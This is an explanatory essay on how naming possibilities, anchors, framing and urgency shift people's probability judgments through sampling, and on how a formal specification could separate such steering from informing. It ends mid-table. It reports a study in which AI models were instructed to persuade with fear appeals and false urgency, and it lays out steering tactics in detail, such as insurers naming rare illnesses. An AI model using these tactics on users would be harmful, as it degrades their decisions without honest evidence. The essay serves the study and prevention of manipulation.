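# Influencing judgments by steering which hypotheses and memories people sample, and how a specification could tell it from informing

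## How a judgment can change without new evidence

People usually judge how likely something is from the few possibilities and memories that come to mind. Anyone who influences what comes to mind can therefore change the judgment without supplying new facts. Advertisers, doctors, campaigners and chatbots all do this, sometimes to the listener's benefit. A rule against manipulation has to prohibit the harmful cases and still permit ordinary informing, and such a rule is hard to write.

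A woman has fever, nausea and fatigue. One friend asks her how likely it is that a gastrointestinal disease caused the symptoms. Another asks how likely it is that the cause is food poisoning, stomach flu or any other gastrointestinal disease. Food poisoning and stomach flu are gastrointestinal diseases, so both questions cover the same illnesses and the two probabilities must be equal.

The pair of questions comes from *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2016), a paper on how people generate the possibilities they reason about. Dasgupta and colleagues put this pair to a computer simulation of a reasoner, using an invented table of diseases and symptoms, and the simulated reasoner gave the longer wording the higher probability. Similarly, *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Tversky and Koehler, reports that people can give the same event different probabilities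 depending on how it is described.

### A reasoner who has thought of everything

To see what is odd about this, it helps to have the ideal case in view. A hypothesis is one possible answer or state of the world that a person could consider. Bayes' rule fixes how much to believe each hypothesis once some data are in. Take the plausibility of the hypothesis beforehand (its prior probability) and multiply it by how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Then divide by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses, so that the results add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and data d:

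P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′, and P(h | d) is the posterior probability of h. Suppose, for example, that a patient has exactly one of three illnesses and the only symptom so far is nausea. The priors and likelihoods below come from the invented table. The priors need not add up to 1, because the division rescales them.

| Illness | Prior weight | Chance of nausea | Product | Posterior |
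|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.596 |
| Stomach flu | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.319 |
| Cold | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.085 |

Before the nausea is taken into account, the two gastrointestinal illnesses together have a probability of 0.35/0.55, or about 64%. The nausea raises this to 91.5% because it is much more common in those two illnesses than in a cold.

Now somebody remarks that it could be food poisoning. Food poisoning already has a row in the calculation, with its prior and likelihood, and the remark changes neither number. The answer stays at 91.5% however the question lists the illnesses.

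The speaker's choice to name this illness might itself be evidence. If the speaker is a nurse who has seen six people from the same canteen that morning, her remark is data and belongs in d along with the nausea. The reasoner's judgment then changes because the reasoner has learned something about the world.

Evidence, then, is anything that would change the beliefs of a reasoner who had already considered every hypothesis and recalled every fact they know. This definition is narrower than the everyday one. A lawyer who reminds a juror of testimony from the first week of the trial may change the verdict without supplying evidence in this sense, since the juror heard the testimony and a reasoner with perfect recall would have weighed it already.

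### A person who has thought of five things

Nobody goes through every hypothesis. The invented table has only eight diseases, but a patient can have several at once, which makes 256 combinations. People rely on a few samples instead. A sample is one hypothesis or memory that comes to mind and counts towards a judgment. The crudest way to use samples is to take a proportion, so someone who thinks of five possible causes, four of them in the gut, puts the probability that the cause is in the gut at 80%. *The samplr package*, which presents software for building sampling models, identifies sampling as a common element in theories of choice, estimation, confidence and probability judgment.

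An example shows why such a person is open to influence. Suppose the correct probability of a gastrointestinal disease is 50% and she draws five samples, each with a 50% chance of being gastrointestinal. Her answers will vary, but they will average 50%. Now suppose the question mentions food poisoning, which is gastrointestinal, and this becomes the first of her five samples. The other four still have a 50% chance each, so her answers average three out of five, or 60%, even though she has learned nothing about her illness. If she had drawn a hundred samples, the same mention would have raised her average only to 50.5%. In the simulation by Dasgupta and colleagues, too, the gap between the two wordings shrank as the reasoner drew more samples.

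In real thinking, what comes to mind depends on what came to mind before, unlike in five independent draws, so naming one illness can bring related illnesses to mind. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* builds its account of judgment on this dependence. Naming a possibility can also lower the estimate. When the question named gastroenteritis and stomach cancer, which fit the symptoms poorly, the simulated reasoner gave gastrointestinal disease a lower probability than it did for the plain question.

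A starting point can change a judgment even when it is obviously irrelevant. In a classic experiment that Dasgupta and colleagues recount, Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a roulette wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then guess what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw 10 guessed lower than those who saw 65, although the wheel gave them no evidence about the answer.

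Anyone can be influenced this way, not only gullible people. Thinking takes time and effort, so stopping after a few samples can be sensible. Dasgupta and colleagues also note that people often come close to Bayes' rule when they are shown the full set of hypotheses, and go wrong when they have to generate the set themselves. Others can influence a judgment by affecting which hypotheses a person generates.

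A listener who knows how her recall is being manipulated can partly protect herself. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a voter who recalls only some of what he has seen, while a persuader makes memories unfavourable to immigration easier to recall. The voter knows exactly how the persuader has changed his recall and corrects for it. If he still recalls no unfavourable memories, he concludes that he probably has few of them and becomes *less* convinced that immigration does harm. Averaged over everything he might have seen and might recall, his belief is the same as it would be without the persuader. His belief in a particular case can still change, however, and under strong manipulation a voter with many memories can end up nearly certain of the wrong answer. The protection on average also depends on his knowing the recall probabilities, which is a lot to expect. A patient who does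 not notice that the question began with food poisoning, for example, cannot correct for its effect.

### Steering, and what to compare it with

Sampling steering is changing a judgment by changing which hypotheses and memories a person samples, apart from the effect of any evidence supplied. The patient who went from 50% to 60% is a pure case, but most real messages mix steering with evidence. If the second friend had also read out a laboratory result, the result would have caused some of the change and the wording the rest, and a rule would have to separate the two.

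Deciding whether a message changed a judgment requires a baseline for comparison. The judgment the person held just before the message is a poor baseline. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many of these changes are for the better. It describes later proposals that instead estimate a person's "natural shifts", such as how someone's tastes would have drifted if no recommender system had chosen their videos. Similarly, the silence baseline is the judgment the same person would have reached if nobody had sent the message. If a patient would have thought of food poisoning by herself a minute later, the friend who named it had little effect on her judgment. The silence baseline is not a guide to accuracy, because people are often badly wrong without any message.

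Three forms of influence recur below. Framing means describing the same facts in different words, as when one butcher labels mince "90% lean" and another labels identical mince "10% fat". The second form is the vivid example, as when a neighbour describes the broken glass from last year's burglary on the evening a couple is deciding whether to buy an alarm. The couple already knew about the burglary, and the retelling doesn't change the burglary rate, but it will be hard for them to think about alarms that evening without thinking of the glass. The third is selective mention, as when an estate agent praises the park and the bakery but doesn't mention the bus depot. Everything the agent says is true, and some of it may be news to the buyer, so this form nearly always mixes evidence with steering.

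### Rules about effects and rules about process

A formal specification is a requirement stated exactly enough that a definite procedure can check whether something meets it. "Do not be manipulative" is not a formal specification, because two honest checkers could disagree about every case. AI safety research typically separates the specification from the means of checking it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a safety specification sets out which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier is a computable procedure that checks whether an action or a policy violates it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also emphasizes the world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave. Many specifications can't be checked without one, because whether an action leads to an unacceptable state depends on how the surroundings respond.

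A specification for influence on people can be effect-based, judging a message by what it does to the listener's beliefs or choices, or process-based, judging it by how it works or what the speaker intends, whatever its effect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses a process-based definition. It calls an output manipulative if it is likely to persuade by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This includes outputs that fail to persuade.

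The two approaches can give different verdicts on the same conversations. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom talked with an AI model that was trying to win them over. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another had only the goal. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such cues, against 8.8% of the second's, by the count of an automated judge. A rule that counts cues would rate the first version far worse. Yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how many changed their beliefs or signed a petition, although both versions persuaded more people than a set of printed arguments did. (On money and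 health, the instructed version did come out ahead on some measures.)

Neither count measures whether people's sampling was steered. The cue count leaves out effects, and the belief count includes people who heard a good argument and accepted it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

One practical advantage of process-based rules is that a checker can apply them to a text before anybody has read it. But their key terms are hard to use. Carroll and colleagues observe that the leading formal definitions of intent are difficult to apply without access to the system's goals and its picture of the world, which nobody can simply read off a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound health research and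 shames the client's body in the same session.

An effect-based rule avoids those difficulties but needs a model of the listener. The words "or stomach flu" may shift a worried patient's judgment by ten points and leave a gastroenterologist's unchanged. The silence baseline, which is the judgment the listener would have reached without the message, can't be observed once she has heard it, so it has to be predicted. Separating evidence from steering also requires a model of what she already knew, because what counts as evidence depends on it. The world model for this kind of specification therefore has to cover the listener's mind, though it can be rough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the general point that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and its use require.

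### The doctor and the insurer

A woman comes home from a trip to the tropics with fever, nausea and fatigue, and blames something she ate. Her doctor asks whether she has thought of malaria. She already knew that malaria occurs where she had been, but it had not come to mind. A man with the same symptoms, who has not been to the tropics, is talking to an agent who sells insurance against serious illness. The agent asks whether he has thought of stomach cancer. He also knew that the disease exists but had not thought of it.

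If we ignore what the two listeners might infer from who is speaking, neither question supplies evidence. Both work by adding a missing hypothesis to a small set of samples. In a made-up example, each listener's estimate for the illness named rises from 0% to 20%, while full consideration of everything they know would put malaria at 15% for her and stomach cancer at 0.1% for him. Compared with asking nothing, both questions have the same effect. But her estimate ends up closer to the fully considered answer (5 points away instead of 15), while his ends up further from it (about 20 points away instead of 0.1).

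A rule against all steering of what people sample would prohibit what the doctor does. A rule against only false statements would permit what the insurer does, and a ban on exploiting mental shortcuts would probably prohibit both or neither. Intent distinguishes these two cases but is less reliable in similar ones. A doctor who lost a patient to a rare disease last week may sincerely raise it with every patient, and leave their judgments as inaccurate as those of the insurer's customer. An insurance agent who is thinking only of the commission may ask about floods when the homeowner lives by a river and had never considered the risk.

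## Choosing a model of how people sample

The rise from 0% to 20% in the example of the doctor and the insurer was made up. To predict such a figure for a real message, a checker needs a sampling model, a mathematical account of how samples come to mind and how a person combines them into a judgment. Psychologists have proposed several, and they disagree about the direction of the effect as well as its size. If a question mentions stomach cancer, one model predicts that a patient with fever and nausea will think gastrointestinal disease less likely, a second predicts that she will think it slightly more likely, and a third predicts no difference.

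### Counting samples

Most of the models build on the simple proportion described earlier, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo estimate. Call the group of hypotheses whose total probability a question asks about its focal set, A. For the question about gastrointestinal disease, A contains every such disease. With N samples, h₁ to h_N, the judged probability of A is:

P̂(A) = (1/N) Σ I[hₙ ∈ A]

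Here I is 1 when a sample belongs to A and 0 otherwise. *Noise in Cognition*, a review of sampling in the mind, explains that the same samples can yield other kinds of answer. For example, their average gives a numerical estimate, and their spread gives a confidence interval.

If every sample comes independently from the posterior, the share is correct on average. Its typical error is √(P(1 − P)/N). For a true probability of 50%, that is 22 percentage points with five samples and 5 with a hundred. But drawing directly from the posterior requires the sum over all hypotheses in Bayes' rule, which sampling was meant to avoid. The models differ mainly in how they draw samples without computing that sum.

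### A chain of hypotheses

Dasgupta and colleagues use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard tool of statistics. It produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on where the last one ended. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Begin at a starting hypothesis. If the question names a hypothesis, the chain starts there. If it names several, the model runs a chain from each and divides the N steps among them. If it names none, the model draws a start from the prior, so that common illnesses tend to come first.
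2. Propose another hypothesis h′, usually one close to the current hypothesis h.
3. Move to h′ with probability min(1, P(d | h′)P(h′) / P(d | h)P(h)). The chain always moves to a more probable hypothesis and sometimes to a less probable one.
4. If the chain does not move, count the current hypothesis again.
5. Repeat until there are N samples, and answer with the share in the focal set.

The fraction in step 3 is the ratio of the two posteriors, because the troublesome sum appears in both and cancels, so the reasoner only has to compare two illnesses at a time. (This form of the fraction assumes that the chain is as likely to propose h′ from h as h from h′.) Dasgupta and colleagues cite evidence that people judge relative probabilities better than absolute ones. They chose this algorithm from a large family and do not claim that people follow it in every detail.

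Three illnesses from the invented table are enough to illustrate the chain. With nausea as the only symptom, prior times likelihood is 0.140 for food poisoning, 0.020 for a cold and 0.005 for stomach cancer. If these are the only possibilities, the exact probability of a gastrointestinal disease is 0.145/0.165, or 87.9%. Each step of the chain proposes one of the other two illnesses at random.

A chain at stomach cancer accepts any proposal, because both alternatives are more probable. Half the time it moves to a cold, which is outside the focal set. A chain at food poisoning also proposes a cold half the time but accepts it only one time in seven (0.020/0.140), so it moves to a cold on one step in fourteen. Food poisoning is a typical example of the focal set, meaning that it is probable given the symptoms, and stomach cancer is an atypical one. The table below gives the average judgment,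 counting the starting hypothesis as the first sample.

| Start of the chain | 5 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Food poisoning, because the question names it | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Stomach cancer, because the question names it | 79.3% | 87.4% |
| Nothing named, start drawn from the gastrointestinal illnesses | 89.4% | 88.0% |
| Nothing named, start drawn from all three illnesses | 77.0% | 87.3% |

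With a hundred samples, the estimate ends within 0.6 points of the exact answer from every starting point, because the start distorts only the early part of the chain and a longer chain dilutes that part.

The last two rows give two possible silence baselines. Naming stomach cancer lowers the judgment by ten points compared with the third row, but raises it by two compared with the fourth, because an unprompted chain sometimes starts at a cold and spends time outside the focal set. Dasgupta and colleagues describe unprompted chains as starting from the prior over hypotheses, but when they explain why atypical examples lower a judgment, they compare against a chain that starts at random inside the focal set. If the starting hypothesis does not count as a sample, naming stomach cancer lowers the judgment compared with the fourth row too, from 83% to 77%. So a specification that adopts this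 model has to state where an unprompted person starts and whether the start counts as a sample.

The same mechanism can make good evidence lower a probability it should raise. Dasgupta and colleagues raised the prior of stomach cancer from 0.05 to 0.06 in their simulation, as if the reasoner had learned that the patient's grandmother had had the disease. This slightly raises the correct probability of a gastrointestinal disease, but the simulated judgment fell because the chain now started at stomach cancer and then moved away from it. Naming examples of the alternative also changed the judgment. The reasoner gave respiratory disease a higher probability when the question set it against "gastroenteritis, stomach cancer, or any other gastrointestinal disease" than when the question named no examples.

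### Anchoring

In the three-illness example, the chain was equally likely to propose either alternative, but Dasgupta and colleagues assume that proposals are local. Their chain is more likely to propose illnesses with symptoms similar to those of the current one, so from one respiratory disease it usually proposes another. Any Metropolis-Hastings chain counts its starting hypothesis too often at first, because it stays there whenever it rejects a proposal, but only a chain with local proposals also counts similar hypotheses too often. In their simulation of a patient with fever and fatigue, a chain that started at a respiratory disease other than flu gave respiratory flu a higher probability, relative to stomach flu, than a chain that started among the gastrointestinal diseases. The gap closed as the number of samples grew.

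Anchoring on numbers works the same way. *Pause before action* applies an account by Lieder and colleagues in which a person repeatedly considers a small change to their current estimate and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Someone who has just seen the roulette wheel stop at 65 starts at 65, moves towards more plausible percentages, and answers while the starting number still affects their estimate.

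Anchoring alone, without a chain, could explain why naming an improbable illness lowers a judgment, but not why naming food poisoning raises it. In an anchoring account, a person starts from the probability of the named illness and adjusts it upwards, but not far enough, to cover the rest of the focal set. Food poisoning is less probable than gastrointestinal disease as a whole, so insufficient adjustment upwards from it can't produce an answer above the one people give when nothing is named.

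Fumarola, Kusmierz and Dekker (2024), in *"Bayesian anchoring" and the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes*, object that Metropolis-Hastings is implausible for hurried decisions because the reasoner needs all the relevant knowledge at once each time she computes the ratio in step 3. In their alternative, she takes in one piece of knowledge at a time. She gives some probability to the anchor being exactly right and spreads the rest over values around it, and each new piece of knowledge moves her estimate part of the way. They illustrate anchoring with a classic experiment in which students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product in reverse order. The median answers were 512 and 2,250, respectively, while the correct answer is 40,320.

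The two accounts of anchoring have different consequences for a specification. In the chain, an irrelevant number changes which samples enter the judgment but leaves the underlying beliefs unchanged. In the model of Fumarola and colleagues, the reasoner treats the number as a possible answer that deserves some belief. A checker using their model would have to decide whether that belief was justified given where the number came from. A surveyor's first guess at the price of a house may deserve a good deal of belief, while a number from a roulette wheel deserves none.

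### Independent samples and retrieval from memory

Importance sampling does without a chain. The person draws hypotheses independently from some convenient distribution Q, such as whatever memory supplies easily, and corrects for Q by giving each sample a weight:

w(h) ∝ P(d | h) P(h) / Q(h)

In importance sampling, the judgment is the weight of the samples inside the focal set divided by the total weight. Suppose the samples inside weigh 4 and those outside weigh 1, which gives 80%. If a mention of stomach cancer adds a sample inside with a weight of 0.1, the judgment becomes 4.1/5.1, or 80.4%. The extra weight is added to both the numerator and the denominator, so naming a member of the focal set can't lower the judgment, however improbable the member is. Dasgupta and colleagues found that people do lower their judgments after atypical examples, which is the main reason to reject importance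 sampling for questions that name possibilities. Importance sampling also can't produce anchoring, because no sample depends on the one before it.

Independent sampling also predicts the wrong result when there are few possibilities. Dasgupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Koehler in which people saw all the alternatives, and naming some of them did not raise the judged probability. An importance sampler would still count the named ones an extra time. A chain visits every hypothesis in a small set often enough that its starting point no longer affects the result.

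In HyGene, a model by Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues, a patient's symptoms remind a doctor of similar past cases. The strength of each memory determines which diagnoses come to mind, and working memory limits how many she can consider together. If she doesn't recall an illness, she can't count it, so a question that names it raises her judgment. Dasgupta and colleagues, whose model competes with HyGene, make two objections. First, considering an improbable illness in HyGene doesn't lead to a search for more alternatives, so mentioning one can't lower the judgment. Second, people can think of combinations they have never met, such as a patient with both a rare infection and a common allergy, and retrieving whole past cases doesn't explain this. The second objection is weaker for judgments about past cases themselves, such as how often a particular bus is late.

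### Noise and a pull towards the middle

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered episodes and sometimes misread one. Each episode carries a mark that says whether the event happened, and with a small probability d the person reads the mark wrongly. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP

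With d = 0.1, a true 5% becomes 14% on average, 50% stays at 50%, and 95% becomes 86%. If people judge n mutually exclusive events separately and then judge the whole group, their separate answers add up to (n − 1)d more, on average, than their answer for the group. For three diseases, the difference would be 20 percentage points.

The errors should cancel in some combinations of judgments. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero, and the model predicts that people's answers will also give zero on average, although each of the four answers may be biased. Costello and Watts found averages very close to zero, which is good evidence that people's judgments have an orderly structure. But the model doesn't explain which episode comes to mind first. The 2012 version also covers only simple probabilities, not those conditional on evidence, so it doesn't cover a question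 about the probability of an illness given symptoms.

The Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater produces the same averages without any misreading. The person draws N independent samples, but treats the raw share with caution because N is small. A single sample would otherwise give a probability of 0% or 100%. The model therefore adds β imaginary samples on each side:

P̂(A) = (number of samples in A + β) / (N + 2β)

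This is the mean of a symmetric Beta prior after it is updated on the samples, as *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) explains in comparing the two theories. The average judgment equals the noisy-recall formula with d = β/(N + 2β), so eight samples with β = 1 give d = 0.1.

The two models predict different spreads of answers. A noisy-recall reasoner can answer 0% or 100%, while a Bayesian sampler with eight samples and β = 1 always answers between 10% and 90%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that four experiments found the narrower spread. The choice of model changes the result of a rule about how many listeners end up nearly certain, but not the result of a rule about the average listener.

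Because the Bayesian sampler draws independently, it predicts that naming a typical example, an atypical one or none makes no difference. It does predict that wording can affect judgments in another way. When people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, they tend to treat the question as having two possible answers, and their estimates drift towards 1/2. When they are asked which day will be the hottest, they consider seven answers, and their estimates drift towards 1/7. With a true probability of 1/7, five samples and one imaginary sample for each possible answer, the average judgment is 24% for the two-way question and 14% for the seven-way question. Since the samples can be identical in both cases, this influence is not strictly sampling steering, and a checker who looked only at which hypotheses come to mind would miss it.

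### Several chains, and when a person stops

A simple chain has trouble when plausible hypotheses form clusters separated by improbable ones. Memory seems to be clustered this way, since people asked to name animals tend to list several pets in a row, then several sea creatures. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, compared three sampling methods on an artificial landscape with fifteen peaks. The simple chain visited the peaks much less evenly than independent sampling did. MC³, a method that runs several coupled chains, soon caught up with independent sampling.

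MC³ runs some chains on a flattened copy of the landscape, where the posterior is raised to the power 1/T with T greater than 1. At T = 2, a valley that was a hundred times less probable than its surroundings becomes only ten times less probable, so these chains cross it easily. The chains occasionally swap positions, which can move the chain on the original landscape to a new patch. Only that chain supplies the samples.

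The human evidence comes from repetitive tasks. When people reproduce a one-second interval hundreds of times, their errors drift. Researchers summarise the drift by an exponent that is 0 when errors are independent and 2 when each error is the last one plus a random step. For people the exponent is about 1. Zhu and colleagues obtained 1.01 from MC³, −0.01 from independent sampling and 1.64 from the simple chain. Castillo and colleagues later compared six samplers on data from people inventing random heights as if drawing them from a bag. The best fit was a relative of MC³ whose proposals also have momentum. *The samplr package* repeats part of that analysis, and the same sampler fits best by a wide margin. These results support several chains as a description of thinking in general, but they don't test how several chains affect steering, because neither task involved anyone naming a possibility.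 If people do sample with several chains, a named hypothesis should keep someone in its patch for less time than the simple chain predicts.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* combines MC³ with imaginary samples and a stopping rule. For a choice between two options, the person samples until one option leads by a set number of samples. This rule produces the reverse of anchoring. Suppose people first decide whether a cloud of dots contains more than 25 dots and then estimate the number. Their estimates move towards 25 if it is far from the true number, and away from 25 if it is close. They move away because people stop sampling only once the samples favour one side, and then base the estimate on those same samples. Experiments found both effects, in judgments of fact as well as perception. In the simulations, anchoring disappeared when the model drew independent samples, and the reverse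 effect disappeared when the number of samples was fixed.

The model should also reproduce the effects of mentioning typical and atypical examples, since its samples depend on one another. The researchers who proposed it believe it does, but they did not simulate these effects.

| Model | Typical mention raises a judgment | Atypical mention lowers it | Estimates move towards a distant starting number |
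|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Yes | No | No |
| HyGene | Yes | No | No |
| Markov chain with local proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy recall | No | No | No |
| Bayesian sampler | No | No | No |
| Autocorrelated Bayesian sampler | Expected | Expected | Yes |

### Why a few samples can be enough

All the effects of a starting hypothesis would be negligible if people drew thousands of samples. The resource-rational argument explains why they don't. Each further sample costs time and effort and improves the answer less than the one before. With independent samples, the expected squared error is P(1 − P)/N. If each sample costs c on the same scale, the total of error and effort is smallest at

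N = √(P(1 − P)/c)

For P = 50% and c = 0.01, the best number of samples is five. If somebody hurries the person and c rises to 0.04, the best number falls to two or three. In the earlier example, naming an illness made it the first of five samples and raised the average judgment from 50% to 60%. It would raise the average to 67% with three samples and to 75% with two. A salesman who says that the offer ends tonight can therefore make his other remarks more effective without adding to them.

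Dasgupta and colleagues cite findings that fit this account: people generate more hypotheses when they are uncertain, and fewer when they are under time pressure or holding something else in mind. Their own model doesn't weigh effort and instead ties N to the time available. They also doubt that every bias comes from saving effort in this way, since some may come from fixed shortcuts that evolved.

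The number of samples probably varies between people too. Bruckner and colleagues modelled a game in which players place a bucket to catch bags dropped from a helicopter hidden by clouds. Children and older adults tend more than others to repeat their last answer or stay close to an irrelevant cue. In the model, this happens because they draw smaller batches of samples. According to *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, the starting point in this type of sampling model determines which bias appears. People who start from their last belief tend to repeat it, while people who start from a point someone else has set end up too close to that point. A rule calibrated on the average adult could therefore permit messages that strongly steer children or older adults.

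Steering can still be harmful. Five samples are a sensible compromise for someone who is thinking alone and whose starting hypothesis comes from her own experience, but that calculation no longer holds when another person picks the starting hypothesis to mislead her.

### What carries over to the next question

A sampler can also save effort by reusing earlier work, and people's answers suggest that they do this. When someone guesses the same quantity twice, the average of the two guesses is more accurate than one guess, but less accurate than the average of guesses by two people. Dasgupta and colleagues reproduced this by starting the chain for each new guess at the last hypothesis of the previous chain. They also considered letting the person keep all the earlier samples. The second guess would then draw on more samples and be more accurate than the first, which Vul and Pashler did not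 find in the original experiment.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* also starts sampling for each question from the last position reached on the previous one. When a choice and an estimate concern the same thing, as with the dots, it reuses the samples themselves. Feedback on the previous choice also changes the imaginary samples for the next one. For example, a person who starts with one imaginary sample on each side and learns that "yes" was right last time adds another on the side of "yes". With five real samples and a true probability of 50%, her average judgment for "yes" becomes 4.5/8, or 56%.

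Steering could therefore outlast the question that caused it. Suppose the insurance agent asks about stomach cancer, then a minute later asks how much cover the man would like. The second question mentions no illness, but the man may still start from stomach cancer when he thinks about it. A checker who examined only the second question would find nothing wrong. To catch the effect, the checker has to leave the first question out of the silence baseline and trace the consequences through the rest of the conversation. How far to trace them is uncertain, because the evidence for reuse comes from people's successive answers to simple tasks and doesn't show how long a speaker's remark influences the listener.

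### Which model for which judgment

For a message that names possibilities, the best choice is currently the Markov chain with local proposals, because its simulations reproduce both the rise in judged probability after typical examples and the fall after atypical ones. When people estimate a number after a comparison, such as a price after "would you pay more than £500?", the autocorrelated Bayesian sampler is better, because the local chain predicts a pull towards £500 even where people are likely to move away from it. If a question changes only how many answers people consider, the Bayesian sampler is enough, and its formula needs no simulation. Judgments drawn from remembered episodes need a model of recall. If the plausible answers lie far apart, or the conversation runs over many questions, the local chain may exaggerate how long a person stays near their starting point, so a checker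 should also run the version with several chains.

The choice of sampling model can change whether a message breaks a rule. Suppose a rule forbids moving a customer's estimate of serious illness more than five points from what the evidence warrants, in either direction. Under importance sampling, an agent who names a very rare cancer raises the estimate by a fraction of a point. Under the chain, he may lower it by ten points and break the rule. The rule should therefore specify its sampling model, including the number of samples, how far a proposal can move, where the chain starts when nobody names a hypothesis, and whether that starting point counts as a sample. The three-illness example showed that the last two can change the direction of an effect. Until experiments settle them, a careful checker can run the model under each plausible assumption and approve a message only if it passes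 under all of them. This will block some harmless messages, possibly including the doctor's question about malaria if the margin is tight.

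## What naming a possibility does to its judged probability

Several experiments test the sampling models' conflicting predictions directly, because they keep the question the same and change only which possibilities it names.

### What a list leaves out

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, to estimate how often a system will fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. One group of students saw six branches and a category for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw only three of the six branches and the same catch-all category. The instructions warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in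 each category.

A student who noticed the gaps would have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Category | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
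| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other" if it had absorbed the missing branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other" gained only 6 of those points. The rest went to the branches that the students could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

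Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. With the first pruned tree, they gave "all other" 21.5%, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should get 44.1%. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other", compared with 16% for the students. Slovic and colleagues' description of them as almost as insensitive as lay people therefore seems harsh, although with groups of 13 and 16 mechanics the difference could be luck. A later study of the same bias, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

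People may spread their answers evenly over whatever categories they see, as the Bayesian sampler predicts, but that can't fully explain the result. With four categories, an even spread would give "all other" 25%, and a pull from 46.8% towards 25% can't end at 14%. People probably failed to think of some causes.

The students may instead have trusted whoever drew the tree and taken the omission of a cause as evidence that it was rare. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying how credible the tree's cover story was. They traced none of the error to credibility. People's failure to think of causes was a major source of error, and uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to added to it.

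### Support theory

*Support Theory* offers a general account of such results. It assigns probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of a description A, as opposed to an alternative B, is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Psychologists say a question *unpacks* a set of possibilities when it names some members and adds "or any other". The theory assumes that unpacking a description usually increases its support and never reduces it. Suppose "death in an accident" has a support of 1 and "death from any other cause" has a support of 9, so the judged probability of an accident is 1/10, or 10%. If naming road accidents and drowning raises the first support to 1.5, the probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. If naming heart disease and cancer instead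 raises the second support to 11, the probability falls to 1/12, or 8%.

The formula also implies that the two sides of a yes-or-no question should add up to 100%, because each side is the other's alternative. With three or more possibilities, the separate answers should add up to more than 100%. *Support Theory* reports experiments that confirm both predictions, and finds that the excess is larger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. But the first prediction doesn't always hold. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some pairs of answers added up to more than 100% and others to less.

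It would be a more serious problem for the theory if naming a possibility lowered the judged probability of the group it belongs to, because the theory doesn't allow for that.

### Doctors and insurance buyers

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested support theory on doctors and medical students. In the first study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others' list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Each doctor's answers had to add up to 100%.

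The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one. Spreading probability evenly would give it 33% with three categories and 17% with six, so the number of lines on the form could explain this drop almost by itself. That makes it hard to tell whether the short list made doctors overlook appendicitis.

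The second study took 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
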